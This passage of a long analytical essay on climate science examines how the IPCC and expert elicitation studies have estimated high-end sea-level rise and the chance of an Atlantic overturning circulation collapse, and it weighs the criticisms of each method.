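For RCP8.5, the experts' typical likely range was 0.7 to 1.2 m, and their typical 90% range was 0.5 to 1.5 m. For a scenario of rapid emission cuts, the likely range was 0.4 to 0.6 m, with almost the same upper end as the IPCC's 0.28 to 0.61 m. Individual experts disagreed a lot. For RCP8.5, 27% of them put the high end at 2 m or more, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. Horton and colleagues noted that the InterAcademy Council had advised the IPCC in 2010 to use formal expert elicitation for key results where practical. The IPCC's 2013 report contained none for sea level.

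*Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300* (Horton and colleagues, 2020) repeated the survey five years later with 106 experts. The experts' likely range for RCP8.5 was now 0.63 to 1.32 m. They gave a 45% chance that the sea would rise above 0.98 m, the top of the IPCC's likely range, up from 42% in the first survey. If the probability outside the IPCC's range were split evenly above and below it, that chance would be 17%.

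The first survey took place while the IPCC was still writing its 2013 report, so both had much the same research to work from. The survey's 83rd percentile was 120 cm, 22 cm above the IPCC's 98 cm. By 2018 the experts had five more years of research to draw on, so comparing their answers with the 2013 report mixes the effect of questioning people individually with the effect of newer research. The second survey and the workshops were close together in time, yet their 83rd percentiles for strong warming were 132 and 174 cm. That 42 cm difference is larger than the 34 cm between the second survey and the IPCC. The way researchers choose experts, question them and combine their answers can therefore affect the estimates more than whether the experts answer alone or write a report together.

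Individual experts have not always given high estimates either. According to Horton and colleagues, experts in a study published in 1996 saw only a 1% chance that sea level would rise more than 1 m by 2100, with warming of up to 4.7°C. Experts questioned in 2012 gave far higher odds.

### Objections to the method

Hylke de Vries of the Dutch weather institute and Roderik van de Wal of Utrecht University reanalysed the answers from the 2013 study. They objected that the experts had given rates for 2100, one ice sheet at a time, while the headline result was a total for the whole century. To calculate that total, the study's researchers had to choose the shape of each distribution, the links between ice sheets and the path between 2010 and 2100. De Vries and van de Wal found that different choices of distribution put the 95th percentile anywhere from 70 to 120 cm. When they counted all 13 experts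 equally, by a method that amounts to averaging percentiles, the 95th percentile fell from 84 to 53 cm and the median rose from 29 to 35 cm.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that the lower figure resulted from averaging the experts' percentiles. They tested this method on the calibration questions of 33 expert panels, and in 18 of them the averaged percentiles fitted the true answers so badly that a standard 5% test would reject them. In a separate check on 62 panels, other researchers weighted experts by their performance on some of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. These weights did better than equal ones.

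I think this answers the 53 cm.

It does not undermine the range of 70 to 120 cm, because that range comes from the choice of distribution, not from averaging. In *Response to commentary*, De Vries and van de Wal (2016) conceded that "consensus distribution" had been a poor name for their result but maintained their main point. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* supports them for Antarctica, where projections depended considerably on how researchers turned the experts' answers into a distribution, especially in the tails.

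De Vries and van de Wal also pointed out that only five of the 13 experts had carried any real weight. They could not reproduce the pooled averages from the published tables, though they said they might have overlooked something. Five experts are few to represent a scientific community, particularly when their selection rested on four test questions. The 2019 study improved on this with 16 questions and eight weighted experts, and removing any one expert or question changed its scores very little. Its experts also described how the processes were linked, so the researchers did not have to make one of the disputed choices themselves.

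Performance weighting can lower the tail as well as raise it. Before the 2018 workshops, some of the researchers ran a trial with nine experts, for 3°C of warming by 2100. Equal weights gave a 95th percentile of 112 cm. Weighting by test scores cut it to 72 cm, and adding the links raised it to 79 cm.

A more serious problem is that the test questions concern quantities that somebody has measured, such as last decade's ice loss in Iceland. A glaciologist may know very well how uncertain those are and still misjudge how fast West Antarctica would lose ice in a climate that nobody has observed. The check on 62 panels shows that experts who do well on some test questions do well on others, but none of those questions concerned the year 2100. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* raises the same problem and adds that experts tend to be overconfident,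 citing past estimates of the speed of light.

Bamber and colleagues compare their weighting to the way climate modellers favour models that reproduce 20th-century temperatures. Both groups test on the past and hope that skill carries over to the future. The comparison is fair, though ice sheets may have thresholds that they did not cross in the recent past. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, so overconfidence is a poor reason to distrust the long tail. It is a bigger concern for the surveys by Horton and colleagues, which had no way to detect it.

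Experts who read the same journals can also be wrong together. Shortly before the workshops, Robert DeConto and David Pollard had published a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and Antarctica loses ice much faster. Bamber and colleagues think this work probably helped to raise the experts' figures, and DeConto was one of the experts in Washington. Respondents to the second survey by Horton and colleagues mentioned the same idea. If 20 experts each give a theory a one-in-five chance because of the same paper, their pooled estimate is also one in five, and all 20 will lower their figures if the paper turns out to be wrong. The experts do not seem to have simply adopted the theory, since their Antarctic estimates lie between projections with and without cliff collapse, and the medians are closer to those without.

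### Why the gap does not show which is right

The experts and the IPCC answered different questions. The IPCC gave a range that its authors thought they could support and declined to put probabilities on anything higher, while the experts had to give a 95th percentile however little they knew. The long upper tail of the experts' estimates may reflect knowledge that the IPCC left out, or it may result from having to give a number without knowing enough. Bamber and colleagues found that uncertainty had grown since 2013, which could mean that the earlier ranges were too narrow or that the newer ones reflect a temporary concern. The IPCC's 2021 report used the workshops' results only in projections that it labelled "low confidence".

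The experts questioned individually were also different people from the IPCC authors, and nobody seems to have compared the IPCC authors' private answers on sea level with the range they later agreed on. In the 2018 workshops, the experts hardly changed their answers after they saw the group's results, which is a small hint that working as a group may not change estimates much. But those experts did not have to agree on a common text or have governments approve it.

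Measurements will not settle the question soon. For 2050, the workshops' 90% range under 2°C of warming is 16 to 49 cm, which is broadly in line with other recent projections. Even the outcome in 2100 would be weak evidence. The second survey's chance of a rise above 98 cm is 45%, while the IPCC's range implies 17% if outcomes above and below the range are equally likely. If the world follows RCP8.5, a rise of more than 98 cm would favour the surveyed experts by a factor of 2.6, and a smaller rise would favour the IPCC by a factor of 1.5.

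## How IPCC reports since 2013 have presented high-end sea-level rise

The experts in the 2018 workshops differed from the IPCC mostly about the upper tail. In 2013, the IPCC had published one range of sea-level rise for each emissions scenario, with a written warning about Antarctica. In 2019 it raised the range for high emissions. In 2021 it kept a similar range and added a much wider projection to its sea-level table, which drew on the experts' answers and covered ice-sheet processes that scientists understand poorly. It did not estimate how likely that projection was.

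### A written warning in 2013

The Fifth Assessment Report projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 m between 1986–2005 and 2100 under RCP8.5, and 0.28 to 0.61 m with rapid emission cuts. According to Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's New Estimates for Increased Sea-Level Rise* (2013), the projections were higher than in the 2007 report because of faster ice flow and better modelling of expanding seawater and melting ice, and partly because of new emissions scenarios.

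The IPCC also expressed less confidence in its model results than their spread might have suggested. *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, the 2021 report's chapter by Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, explains that the 2013 report took the range that held 90% of model results for the expansion of warming seawater and called it only "likely".

Antarctica's contribution was harder to project because nobody could yet say how ice discharge there depended on warming. The IPCC's 2013 report therefore used the same range of future discharge for every emissions scenario and treated every value in it as equally probable. Snowfall, which adds ice, does increase with warming, so the report projected that Antarctica would add 6 cm to sea level by 2100 with rapid emission cuts but only 4 cm under RCP8.5.

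The IPCC warned that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level, "if initiated", could push the sea "substantially above the likely range" this century. It had medium confidence that the extra rise "would not exceed several tenths of a metre", according to a table reproduced by GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports. A planner who took that to mean 0.3 m could add it to the top of the range and get about 1.3 m, but the IPCC gave no probability for such a figure.

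*Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, 2025) explains why the IPCC's 2013 report found no consensus on the probability of an ice-sheet collapse. The report cited the first expert study by Bamber and Aspinall, in which the experts' estimates varied too widely to show agreement. Critics of the IPCC see the same spread as a reason to include more extreme outcomes in the published range.

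### Two ways for ice to retreat quickly

Where the ground under an ice sheet lies below sea level and slopes down toward the interior, retreat can cause further retreat. Glaciologists call this marine ice-sheet instability. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the bed and begins to float. Ice floats once it is less than about 1.12 times as thick as the water is deep, so the ice at a grounding line is about 670 m thick in 600 m of water and about 1,120 m thick in 1,000 m. If the line retreats from the shallower spot to the deeper one, the ice crossing it is two-thirds thicker, so even at the same speed, two-thirds more ice would reach the sea each year. The glacier then thins, more of it floats, and the line retreats again.

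Many Antarctic grounding lines sit on high points in the bed, which limit how much ice warm water can reach, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels* (2026). Recent modelling suggests that many are not yet in runaway retreat, but some are so close to a threshold that a tiny increase in melting leads to a very different outcome. Nobody has mapped the bed precisely along much of the coast.

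Marine ice-cliff instability begins when a floating ice shelf disappears. Surface meltwater can force cracks open until the shelf breaks up, a process called hydrofracture, leaving a bare ice cliff facing the sea. In 1,000 m of water, a cliff of ice barely thick enough to rest on the seabed would stand about 120 m above the surface and could collapse under its own weight. If it does, it exposes another cliff further inland, which is often taller because the water there is deeper.

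Scientists had discussed ice-sheet instability for decades. Clark et al. (2015) thought it might already have begun in parts of West Antarctica but would affect only a few ice streams this century. New projections that included instability fell largely within the IPCC's 2013 range, so Clark et al. considered an extra rise of several tens of centimetres less likely than before.

### The ice-cliff projection and its revisions

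A year later, DeConto and Pollard published a much more alarming result from their ice-cliff model in *Nature*. They wanted to explain why the sea stood 5 to 20 m higher in the Pliocene, about three million years ago, when the world was up to 3°C warmer than now. Their model lost ice on that scale only when it included hydrofracture and cliff collapse. Under high emissions, the same model projected that Antarctica alone would add more than 1 m to sea level by 2100 and more than 15 m by 2500. When the model included ocean warming but not cliff collapse, West Antarctica retreated less than a tenth as fast. Within about two months, an IPCC poster (2016) listed the finding among the main advances since the IPCC's last report.

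Lipscomb and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the projection, and researchers have since challenged all of them. One was that only cliff collapse could explain how high the seas were in the Pliocene. In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues showed that other processes could account for a rise of up to 15 m. The 2021 IPCC report puts the Pliocene rise at 5 to 25 m, so the case for cliff collapse depends on the true value being above 15 m.

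DeConto and Pollard had also assumed that warm air would break up the ice shelves before 2100. In 2021 they and their co-authors revised the atmospheric part of the model, which delayed this breakup and cut Antarctica's projected contribution to sea-level rise this century to 0.5 m or less, even with cliff collapse included.

The remaining assumption was that the model represented cliff failure correctly, although nobody had observed the process at a present-day Antarctic ice shelf. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues put a physically based rule for cliff failure into three ice-sheet models and tested it on Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica. When they forced the grounding line to retreat for several decades and then let the ice respond, it sped up and thinned, which tended to stabilise the cliffs.

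Over eight years, the projected Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 fell from more than a metre to half a metre at most. The newest tests suggest that cliff collapse may add little or nothing this century, but Carbon Brief notes that researchers are still debating whether cliffs could collapse in that time. The estimates for after 2100 have fallen much less. In the projections that Fox-Kemper and colleagues derived from the revised model, Antarctica still adds 1.4 to 3.7 m by 2150 under high emissions.

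The 2013 report's warning that Antarctica could add "several tenths of a metre" more than expected has held up well by comparison. The revised cliff model's central estimate is that Antarctica will add 0.34 m by 2100, 0.30 m more than the report expected.

### The ranges of 2019 and 2021

The IPCC's *Special Report on the Ocean and Cryosphere in a Changing Climate* (2019) raised the projection for RCP8.5 to 0.84 m by 2100, with a likely range of 0.61 to 1.10 m. It kept the IPCC's 2013 figures for everything except Antarctica, which it reassessed using five newer modelling studies. The summary approved by governments said, with low confidence, that instabilities could take Antarctica's contribution well above the likely range, and added that "this high impact risk merits attention". It gave no number for this risk by 2100.

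The table uses figures from Fox-Kemper and colleagues, who restated the older projections relative to 1995–2014. The restated projections are about 3 cm lower than those first published.

| IPCC report | Antarctica's contribution by 2100, high emissions (m) | Total rise by 2100, high emissions (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.71 (0.49–0.95) |
| 2019 | 0.12 (0.03–0.28) | 0.81 (0.58–1.07) |
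| 2021, likely range | 0.12 (0.03–0.34) | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) |
| 2021, low confidence | 0.19 (0.02–0.56) | 0.88 (0.63–1.60) |

Between 2013 and 2021, the top of the likely range rose by only 6 cm, while the bottom rose by 14 cm. The last row of the table shows a bigger change. The 2021 report limits the likely range to processes that could be projected with at least medium confidence. It states that the range excludes processes "characterized by deep uncertainty", meaning that experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities, and puts those processes in a separate column of the report's own table.

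The report used a probability box to combine methods that disagree. Suppose one method puts the middle two-thirds of its probability between 20 and 60 cm, and another between 40 and 110 cm. The box takes the lower of the two bottom ends and the higher of the two top ends, giving a range of 20 to 110 cm. It shows how far the methods differ without deciding which is right.

The low-confidence box for 2100 combines the likely range with projections from the revised cliff model and the 2018 expert workshops. Its top, 1.60 m, comes from the workshops, since the cliff model's upper figure is only 1.19 m. Weaker evidence for cliff collapse would therefore have little effect on the IPCC's high-end number for 2100, except to the extent that DeConto and Pollard's paper had influenced the experts. It would matter much more for 2150, because the top of that box, 4.8 m, comes from the cliff model, while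 the workshops' upper figure is 2.9 m. By 2300 the IPCC gives 1.7 to 6.8 m without cliff collapse and up to 16 m with it.

The cliff model and the workshops both have a median of about 1.0 m for 2100 under high emissions, and the likely range ends at 1.01 m. If either method is right, the chance of a rise above the likely range is roughly one half. Yet the chapter tells cautious planners that "likely" implies up to a 16% chance of a higher rise. That figure holds only if the processes excluded from the likely range add nothing, but a reader could easily take it for the total chance of a higher rise.

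The chapter does not give the low-confidence projections a probability, but it describes how a very large rise could happen. Ice shelves would break up early, both instabilities would set in around Antarctica, and Greenland would lose ice faster than projected. Because all these processes depend on warming, they would tend to happen together. The 95th percentile of the low-confidence projections is 2.3 m by 2100. The chapter identifies Thwaites Glacier as the best place to watch for early signs, since at its present rate of retreat its grounding line would reach deeper bedrock in about 30 years.

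Robert Kopp, a lead author of the chapter, and colleagues (2023) explained the two sets of figures as a way to alert readers to ambiguity without overshadowing the projections that scientists trust more. Kopp had also co-written the workshop study and the paper on the revised cliff model, and Jonathan Bamber contributed to the chapter, so the team behind the low rating included people who had worked on the research. According to Lipscomb and colleagues, the IPCC rated the workshops low partly because nobody knew how many of the experts had allowed for poorly understood processes.

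This largely answers Oppenheimer's complaint that the 2007 report gave planners words when they needed numbers. The numbers are now in the main table, and the IPCC's chart shows the worst case as a dotted line above the shaded ranges. Sea wall designers still have to decide how much weight to give the worst case.

### One distribution instead of two

Benjamin Grandey and colleagues tried to remove that decision by fusing the model projections with those based on expert judgment. Their single distribution has a 95th percentile of 1.9 m by 2100 under high emissions. Roderik van de Wal, who had criticised the first expert study, took another approach with a group of co-authors. van de Wal et al. looked for the highest rise that they considered physically plausible with 5°C of warming. They added 0.36 m from expanding seawater, 0.27 m from glaciers, 0.29 m from Greenland, 0.59 m from Antarctica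 and 0.04 m from water on land:

0.36 + 0.27 + 0.29 + 0.59 + 0.04 = 1.55 m

That total assumes that every part reaches its high value together. If the parts are independent, the result is 1.27 m.

| Estimate for 2100, strong warming | High-end rise (m) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| van de Wal et al. | 1.27–1.55 | highest plausible, no probability |
| IPCC 2021, better-understood processes | 1.6 | 95th percentile |
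| Grandey and colleagues | 1.9 | 95th percentile |
| IPCC 2021, low confidence | 2.3 | 95th percentile |
| Bamber and colleagues | 2.4 | 95th percentile |

Combining projections into a single distribution requires a judgment about how much to trust each one. The IPCC's projection based on better-understood processes gives a 5% chance of more than 1.6 m of sea-level rise, and the projection based on the workshops gives 17%. Weighting them equally makes the chance 11%, and weighting the first three times as heavily makes it 8%. A planner can use either combined figure, but the evidence does not settle which is better, and a single published curve won't show how much the figure depends on the weighting.

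A probability box avoids choosing weights, but it becomes very wide. *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1* (Nauels, Möller and colleagues, September 2026) compared seven emulators, simple models that imitate the results of complex ones with little computation. Running them all with the same 600 simulated climates produced 13 sets of projections. For a scenario close to current climate policies, the central estimate of sea-level rise for 2300 is 2.08 m, and the box runs from 0.97 to 11 m.

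The highest upper figure from any of the 13 sets is 11 m. It probably comes from a method that includes cliff collapse, because the IPCC's projections without cliff collapse reach only 6.8 m, even under much higher emissions. One extreme method is enough to set the top of a box, and adding methods can widen the box but never narrow it. Committees that drop outliers risk making the range too narrow. Nauels and colleagues found that the differences came mainly from the sea-level models, especially their treatment of Antarctica. The emulators' results for expanding seawater and glaciers were closer, but largely because the emulators share formulas and calibration data.

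### High-end figures in planners' hands

Between the IPCC reports of 2013 and 2021, planners who wanted an estimate of unlikely but extreme sea-level rise had to look outside the IPCC's reports. In 2017 several US agencies published an "Extreme" scenario of 2.5 m by 2100. They based it on a 2014 study by Kopp and colleagues, who had fitted a long-tailed curve to the IPCC's ranges and Bamber and Aspinall's Antarctic figures and found a 0.1% chance of a rise of more than 2.45 m. The agencies added that the processes in DeConto and Pollard's model could make such a rise much more probable.

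Local governments went further. A report for Boston, published a few months after the *Nature* paper, gave 3.2 m as the "maximum possible" rise. California's high-end figure was 1.4 m in 2013, 3.1 m in 2018 and 2.0 m in 2024. The 2018 guidance applied its figure to any asset whose failure would seriously harm public health, safety or the environment. California lowered its figure after the US agencies dropped the Extreme scenario in 2022 as "less plausible".

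Lipscomb and colleagues call this "whiplash" and blame scientists, journalists and agencies for treating a new result as settled. They propose that planners spend money only in response to claims supported by several independent lines of good evidence, with at least medium confidence. Suppose engineers design a levee for 1 m of rise, with an option to raise it later to handle 1.5 m, and a new paper then claims that 3 m is possible. The engineers should leave room for 3 m if that costs little, but wait if it means buying a wider strip of land now.

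New Zealand has roughly followed this rule. Its high-end scenario was 1.05 m in 2017 and 1.1 m in 2024, and it uses the IPCC's low-confidence figures only as a further stress test for long-lived coastal development. The 2018 British guidance mentioned cliff collapse and kept its existing high-end scenario.

The criticism of how planners used the numbers is convincing, but Lipscomb and colleagues go too far in suggesting an emerging consensus that scientists can rule out more than 1.5 m by 2100. By their own account, the IPCC's better-understood processes alone leave a 5% chance of more than 1.6 m under high emissions. Part of the difference is that the IPCC ranges include uncertainty about warming, according to the European Environment Agency's *Observed and projected change in global mean sea level*, while van de Wal's group fixed warming at 5°C. That group also relied on a judgment that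 the large ice shelves are unlikely to collapse this century.

Their proposed rule is also one-sided, because it asks for good evidence before planners widen a range upward. Brysse and her colleagues think scientists already do much the same. Waiting for that evidence does little harm if engineers can raise a wall later, but it may do more if a new town is being built on low ground. According to its summary, *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity* linked the cliff simulations to a set of probabilistic projections and concluded that the extent of any extra rise will not become clear until after mid-century.

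### Are the ranges still too low?

Some scientists think the newer ranges are still too low. In December 2020, several past and present IPCC authors argued in the journal *One Earth* that sea-level rise was far more likely to exceed the IPCC's range than to fall below it, and proposed new terms that would not hide the worst cases. ICCI, a network that campaigns on the world's ice, summarised the paper in *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios*. The IPCC added the low-confidence column in 2021.

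The complaint has continued since. *The critical role of grounding zones*, a guest post on Carbon Brief, argues that ice sheets are shrinking faster than models project. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) reports that they add about four times as much to sea level as they did in the 1990s, and describes continued ice loss as an existential threat. Millman et al. concluded in 2026 that planners should prepare for more than 1 m of sea-level rise by 2100 if emissions stay on their current middle-to-high path, and that more than 2 m this century is "a real possibility".

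Millman and colleagues doubt the IPCC's two lowest scenarios partly because governments are not cutting emissions fast enough, which would make those scenarios unlikely even if the sea-level projections for them were perfect. The 1 m rise they suggest planning for is above the IPCC's likely range for the path they describe, 0.55 to 0.90 m, but planning for 1 m does not mean expecting it.

Measurements so far do not show that the central estimates are too low. If the rate and acceleration that satellites recorded between 1993 and 2018 continued, the sea would rise by 0.73 m by 2100, close to the IPCC's median for high emissions. This comparison, like the earlier ones, provides little information about high-end rise. Better maps of the ground under the ice would be more useful for that, and about 80 scientists met in Edinburgh in May 2025 to discuss how to make them, according to Siegert (2026).

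### The next report

In early 2025, governments approved an outline for Working Group I's part of the Seventh Assessment Report that includes a chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points. Nauels and colleagues plan to run their emulators with the new emissions scenarios that will inform the report. Nobody has announced whether the report will keep the separate low-confidence column.

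The new scenarios may lower the headline figure for sea-level rise even if scientists' views on Antarctica don't change. In Hausfather's calculation, the highest new scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6°C for SSP5-8.5. The likely range in the 2021 report ends at 0.81 m for 3°C of warming and 0.92 m for 4°C, so the top of the likely range under the highest scenario could fall from 1.01 m to about 0.85 m. Journalists misread a similar drop in 2007 as a cut to the worst case.

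## The Atlantic overturning circulation: how the IPCC has judged the chance of collapse

The IPCC has judged the chance that the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse in each of its physical-science volumes since 2007. It never raised its estimate of the likelihood, but its confidence fell, and in 2021 it stopped giving a likelihood at all. Measurements will eventually show if a sea-level projection is too low, but a projection that the circulation will keep flowing can match measurements for decades and still be wrong, because the circulation may weaken slowly and then collapse.

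The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns colder, fresher water south at depth. It moves roughly 20 million cubic metres of water a second, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *Shutdown* (2023). *Atlantic Heat Conveyor (Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation)* (Cunningham, Marsh and colleagues, 2010) reports that it keeps the UK 3 to 5°C warmer than other places at similar latitudes.

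Salt helps keep the circulation going. Salty water that cools in the far north becomes dense enough to sink, and more water flows in behind it. Warming, rain and meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The weaker flow then brings less salt north, which makes the water lighter still. The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed long ago that a circulation of this kind could flip between "on" and "off" states, but *Atlantic overturning* notes that it is unclear whether the real one can.

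A collapse would cool the Nordic countries severely while surrounding regions warmed, according to 44 scientists who signed the *Open Letter by Climate Scientists to the Nordic Council of Ministers* (2024). They also expect it to shift the tropical rain belts, raise sea levels along the American Atlantic coast and threaten farming in north-western Europe.

### The likelihood stayed the same and the confidence fell

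| IPCC report | Collapse before 2100 | Stated chance | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | "very unlikely" | under 10% | none |
| 2013 | "very unlikely" | under 10% | high, in the chapter |
| 2019, special report on the ocean | "very unlikely" | under 10% | medium |
| 2021 | will not happen | none | medium |

The 2007 judgment rested on climate models. On average, they projected that the circulation would weaken by 25% by the end of the century. Individual results ranged from almost no change to a weakening of more than 50%, and none showed a collapse. The IPCC considered it too early to judge the likelihood of a collapse after 2100. In the same year, Working Group II expressed low confidence in how much climate change it would take to cause an abrupt transition. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure that the chance was under 10% without knowing roughly where the threshold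 was.

The 2019 report also judged a collapse by 2300 about as likely as not with high emissions, and very unlikely with low ones.

Leaving out a probability at medium confidence follows the IPCC's guidance, but the IPCC stopped giving one just as it was becoming less sure that the circulation would not collapse. Readers have since supplied their own. Guy Midgley, who directs the School for Climate Studies at Stellenbosch University, summarised the 2021 position as "unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale means a probability of up to 33%. Two Danish researchers, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, summarised it as "very unlikely", which means up to 10%.

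### What the models' agreement is worth

A US government assessment, NOAA's *Abrupt Climate Change*, explicitly based its judgment that a collapse this century was "very unlikely" on the fact that no comprehensive model projected one. That inference is sound only if the models do not share an error.

Suppose the chance of a collapse is 1% if the models are right about the ocean's stability, and 25% if they are all too stable. A team that is 80% sure the models are right should put the overall chance at about 6% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 25), and a team that is only 50% sure should put it at 13%, which is no longer "very unlikely". Adding more models with the same flaw changes neither figure. So a fall in confidence from high to medium can mean a higher estimate of the risk, although few readers of a summary would take it that way.

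The 2100 cutoff also matters because, as Penn State geoscientist Klaus Keller warned in AZoCleantech's *MOC Projections are Deeply Uncertain*, a collapse can begin long after it has been triggered. He compared the IPCC's statement to telling someone who has just jumped off a cliff that they are very unlikely to feel pain in the next few seconds.

### Experts asked in 2005 and 2006

While the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues questioned 52 scientists individually about several possible climate tipping points (*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, 2009). They defined collapse of the Atlantic circulation as a permanent end to deep mixing in the Labrador Sea together with a cut of at least 80% in the deep water flowing over the ridge between Greenland and Scotland. They asked how likely it was that warming up to 2200 would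 trigger this, even if the collapse itself came later.

Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability. The lower one is the most the expert would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper one is the least the expert would sell it for. A wide gap means the expert doesn't know how likely the event is. Sixteen experts gave figures for the circulation, four thought probabilities were inappropriate, and two thought the event would not be dangerous because general warming would outweigh the local cooling.

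With less than 2°C of warming above the 2000 level, fewer than half of the experts thought the chance of collapse might exceed 10%. With 2 to 4°C, most thought it might. With more than 4°C, most put even the lower end of their probability range at 10% or above.

Those answers concern a different event and a later date from the IPCC's. An earlier study by Zickfeld and colleagues, which Kriegler and colleagues cite, is a closer match. The researchers interviewed 12 scientists about a shutdown by 2100. Those who considered one possible gave chances of 0 to 20% for low warming, 0 to 60% for medium warming and 5 to 95% for high warming. The IPCC's "under 10%" covered all its emission scenarios, so it was more reassuring than most of the range the scientists gave for high warming.

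This evidence is weaker than that from the ice-sheet workshops. Kriegler's team asked no test questions like those Cooke's method uses to weight experts, and they acknowledged that volunteers may have been more worried than their colleagues. Being asked about a disaster may also lead people to give it a higher probability. Still, the experts were far less certain than the IPCC's single phrase implied.

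### A predicted date

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, went further than the IPCC by estimating when the collapse would come. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they inferred its strength from sea surface temperatures going back to 1870. A weaker circulation brings less heat to the ocean south of Greenland. They took the surface temperature there and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming.

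Their method looks for signs that a system is losing stability. A marble in a deep bowl returns quickly to the bottom after a nudge. In a shallower bowl it returns more slowly and wanders further. In the temperature record, the equivalent signs are that each month resembles the last more closely (higher autocorrelation) and that the swings get larger (higher variance). The Ditlevsens described the strength of the circulation, X, with the equation

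change in X = −(A(X − m)² + λ) + random noise

where A and m are constants and λ stands for the pressure on the system. While λ is negative, X has a stable value. When λ reaches zero, that value disappears and X falls away. After a disturbance X returns at a rate of 2√(A|λ|), and the variance is inversely proportional to that rate. So when λ has covered three-quarters of the distance to zero, X returns half as fast and its variance has doubled.

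The Ditlevsens found that both signs had risen above their normal range since about 1970. They assumed that λ had been moving toward zero at a constant rate since 1924, fitted the equation to the record, and calculated that λ would reach zero in 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

The preprint gave the interval as 2034 to 2128, and the journal version gave it as 2025 to 2095. The Ditlevsens then found two coding errors and published a correction in August 2025 with the current figures.

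Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, raise a more basic problem. The Ditlevsens' equation always contains a tipping point, so fitting it can only estimate when a collapse will come, not whether one will. Morr's team replaced the squared term with a cubic one, which allows but doesn't require a tipping point. The new equation fitted the record at least as well and projected a smooth weakening with no collapse. They then used it to generate 1,000 artificial records in which no collapse was coming. When they ran the original method on these records, it typically predicted a collapse around the middle of this century.

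They also recalculated the uncertainty without changing the equation. The original method penalised small values of A, and removing that penalty widened the interval to 2042–2834, or to 2042–5108 with an improved version of the code. The estimate also depends on the temperature record used. When the Ditlevsens subtracted the global average once, as other researchers do, instead of twice, their estimate moved to 2123.

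A 150-year record may also be too short for this kind of warning. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, tested the signals in a complex climate model. The signals gave up to 250 years' notice of a collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

The criticism is convincing about the date, but it doesn't show that the circulation is safe. Morr and colleagues write that they do not dispute that it might collapse or that it may already have become less stable.

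### The letter of October 2024

The scientists who wrote to the Nordic ministers argued that recent research suggested the IPCC "has underestimated this risk", and that passing the tipping point was a serious possibility within the next few decades. They added that "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse was not reassuring, and that a collapse might be triggered this century but be complete only in the next. One of them, Thomas Stocker of the University of Bern, had helped lead the 2007 chapter that called a collapse this century very unlikely.

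For the claim of underestimation they cited four studies that look for early-warning signals. One was the Ditlevsens' paper, and another was by Niklas Boers, who signed the letter and later co-wrote the critique with Morr. A third, *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024), found that the usual statistical signals depend on the period analysed. The four studies are therefore less independent, and some of them less solid, than the list suggests, but the point about medium confidence does not depend on them.

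The letter was part of the reason for a Nordic workshop in October 2025 and the report that followed, according to the Arctic Centre's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation*. The Swedish weather agency, SMHI, now describes it as a serious possibility that the AMOC will cross the tipping point before 2100 and collapse almost completely in the 22nd century (*Nordic report highlights risks linked to AMOC tipping*, 2026).

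### What newer models show

Van Westen and his co-authors also produced the first collapse in one widely used complex climate model, by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. Their result shows that the circulation can collapse in such models, but not that the warming expected this century would cause it to.

In 2025 Jonathan Baker of the UK's Met Office and colleagues ran 34 climate models under extreme conditions, including a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The circulation slowed by 20 to 80% but did not stop in any of them, according to a news report reposted by Human Progress as *Vital Atlantic Ocean currents are unlikely to completely collapse this century*. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up to the surface, which has to sink again somewhere. The study did not rule out a collapse after 2100.

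The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. An 80% cut would reduce the flow from the present 20 million cubic metres a second to about 4 million. Baker's team would not count that as a collapse, but it is close to the event Kriegler's experts were asked about. Rahmstorf objected on RealClimate that some overturning remains in any "shutdown" and the Northern Hemisphere still cools massively.

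Drijfhout, Rahmstorf and colleagues (2025) examined model runs that continue past 2100. The deep circulation essentially ceased in every model with very high emissions, and sometimes with intermediate or low emissions. Deep mixing in the northern seas stopped first, around the middle of this century. The researchers later corrected some of the likelihood figures in the paper's closing paragraph. Climate modellers have since dropped the very high emissions scenario as implausible, so the shutdowns with lower emissions matter more.

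*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025), a preprint, found that warning signals in the real ocean matched those in models only when the models had warmed beyond the Paris Agreement's goal. This suggests that the circulation is too stable in the models. But *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (2026) examined a common worry about the models, that they neglect meltwater from Greenland, and found that the meltwater made little difference to how abruptly the circulation weakens or whether it recovers.

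### Understatement, or divided evidence?

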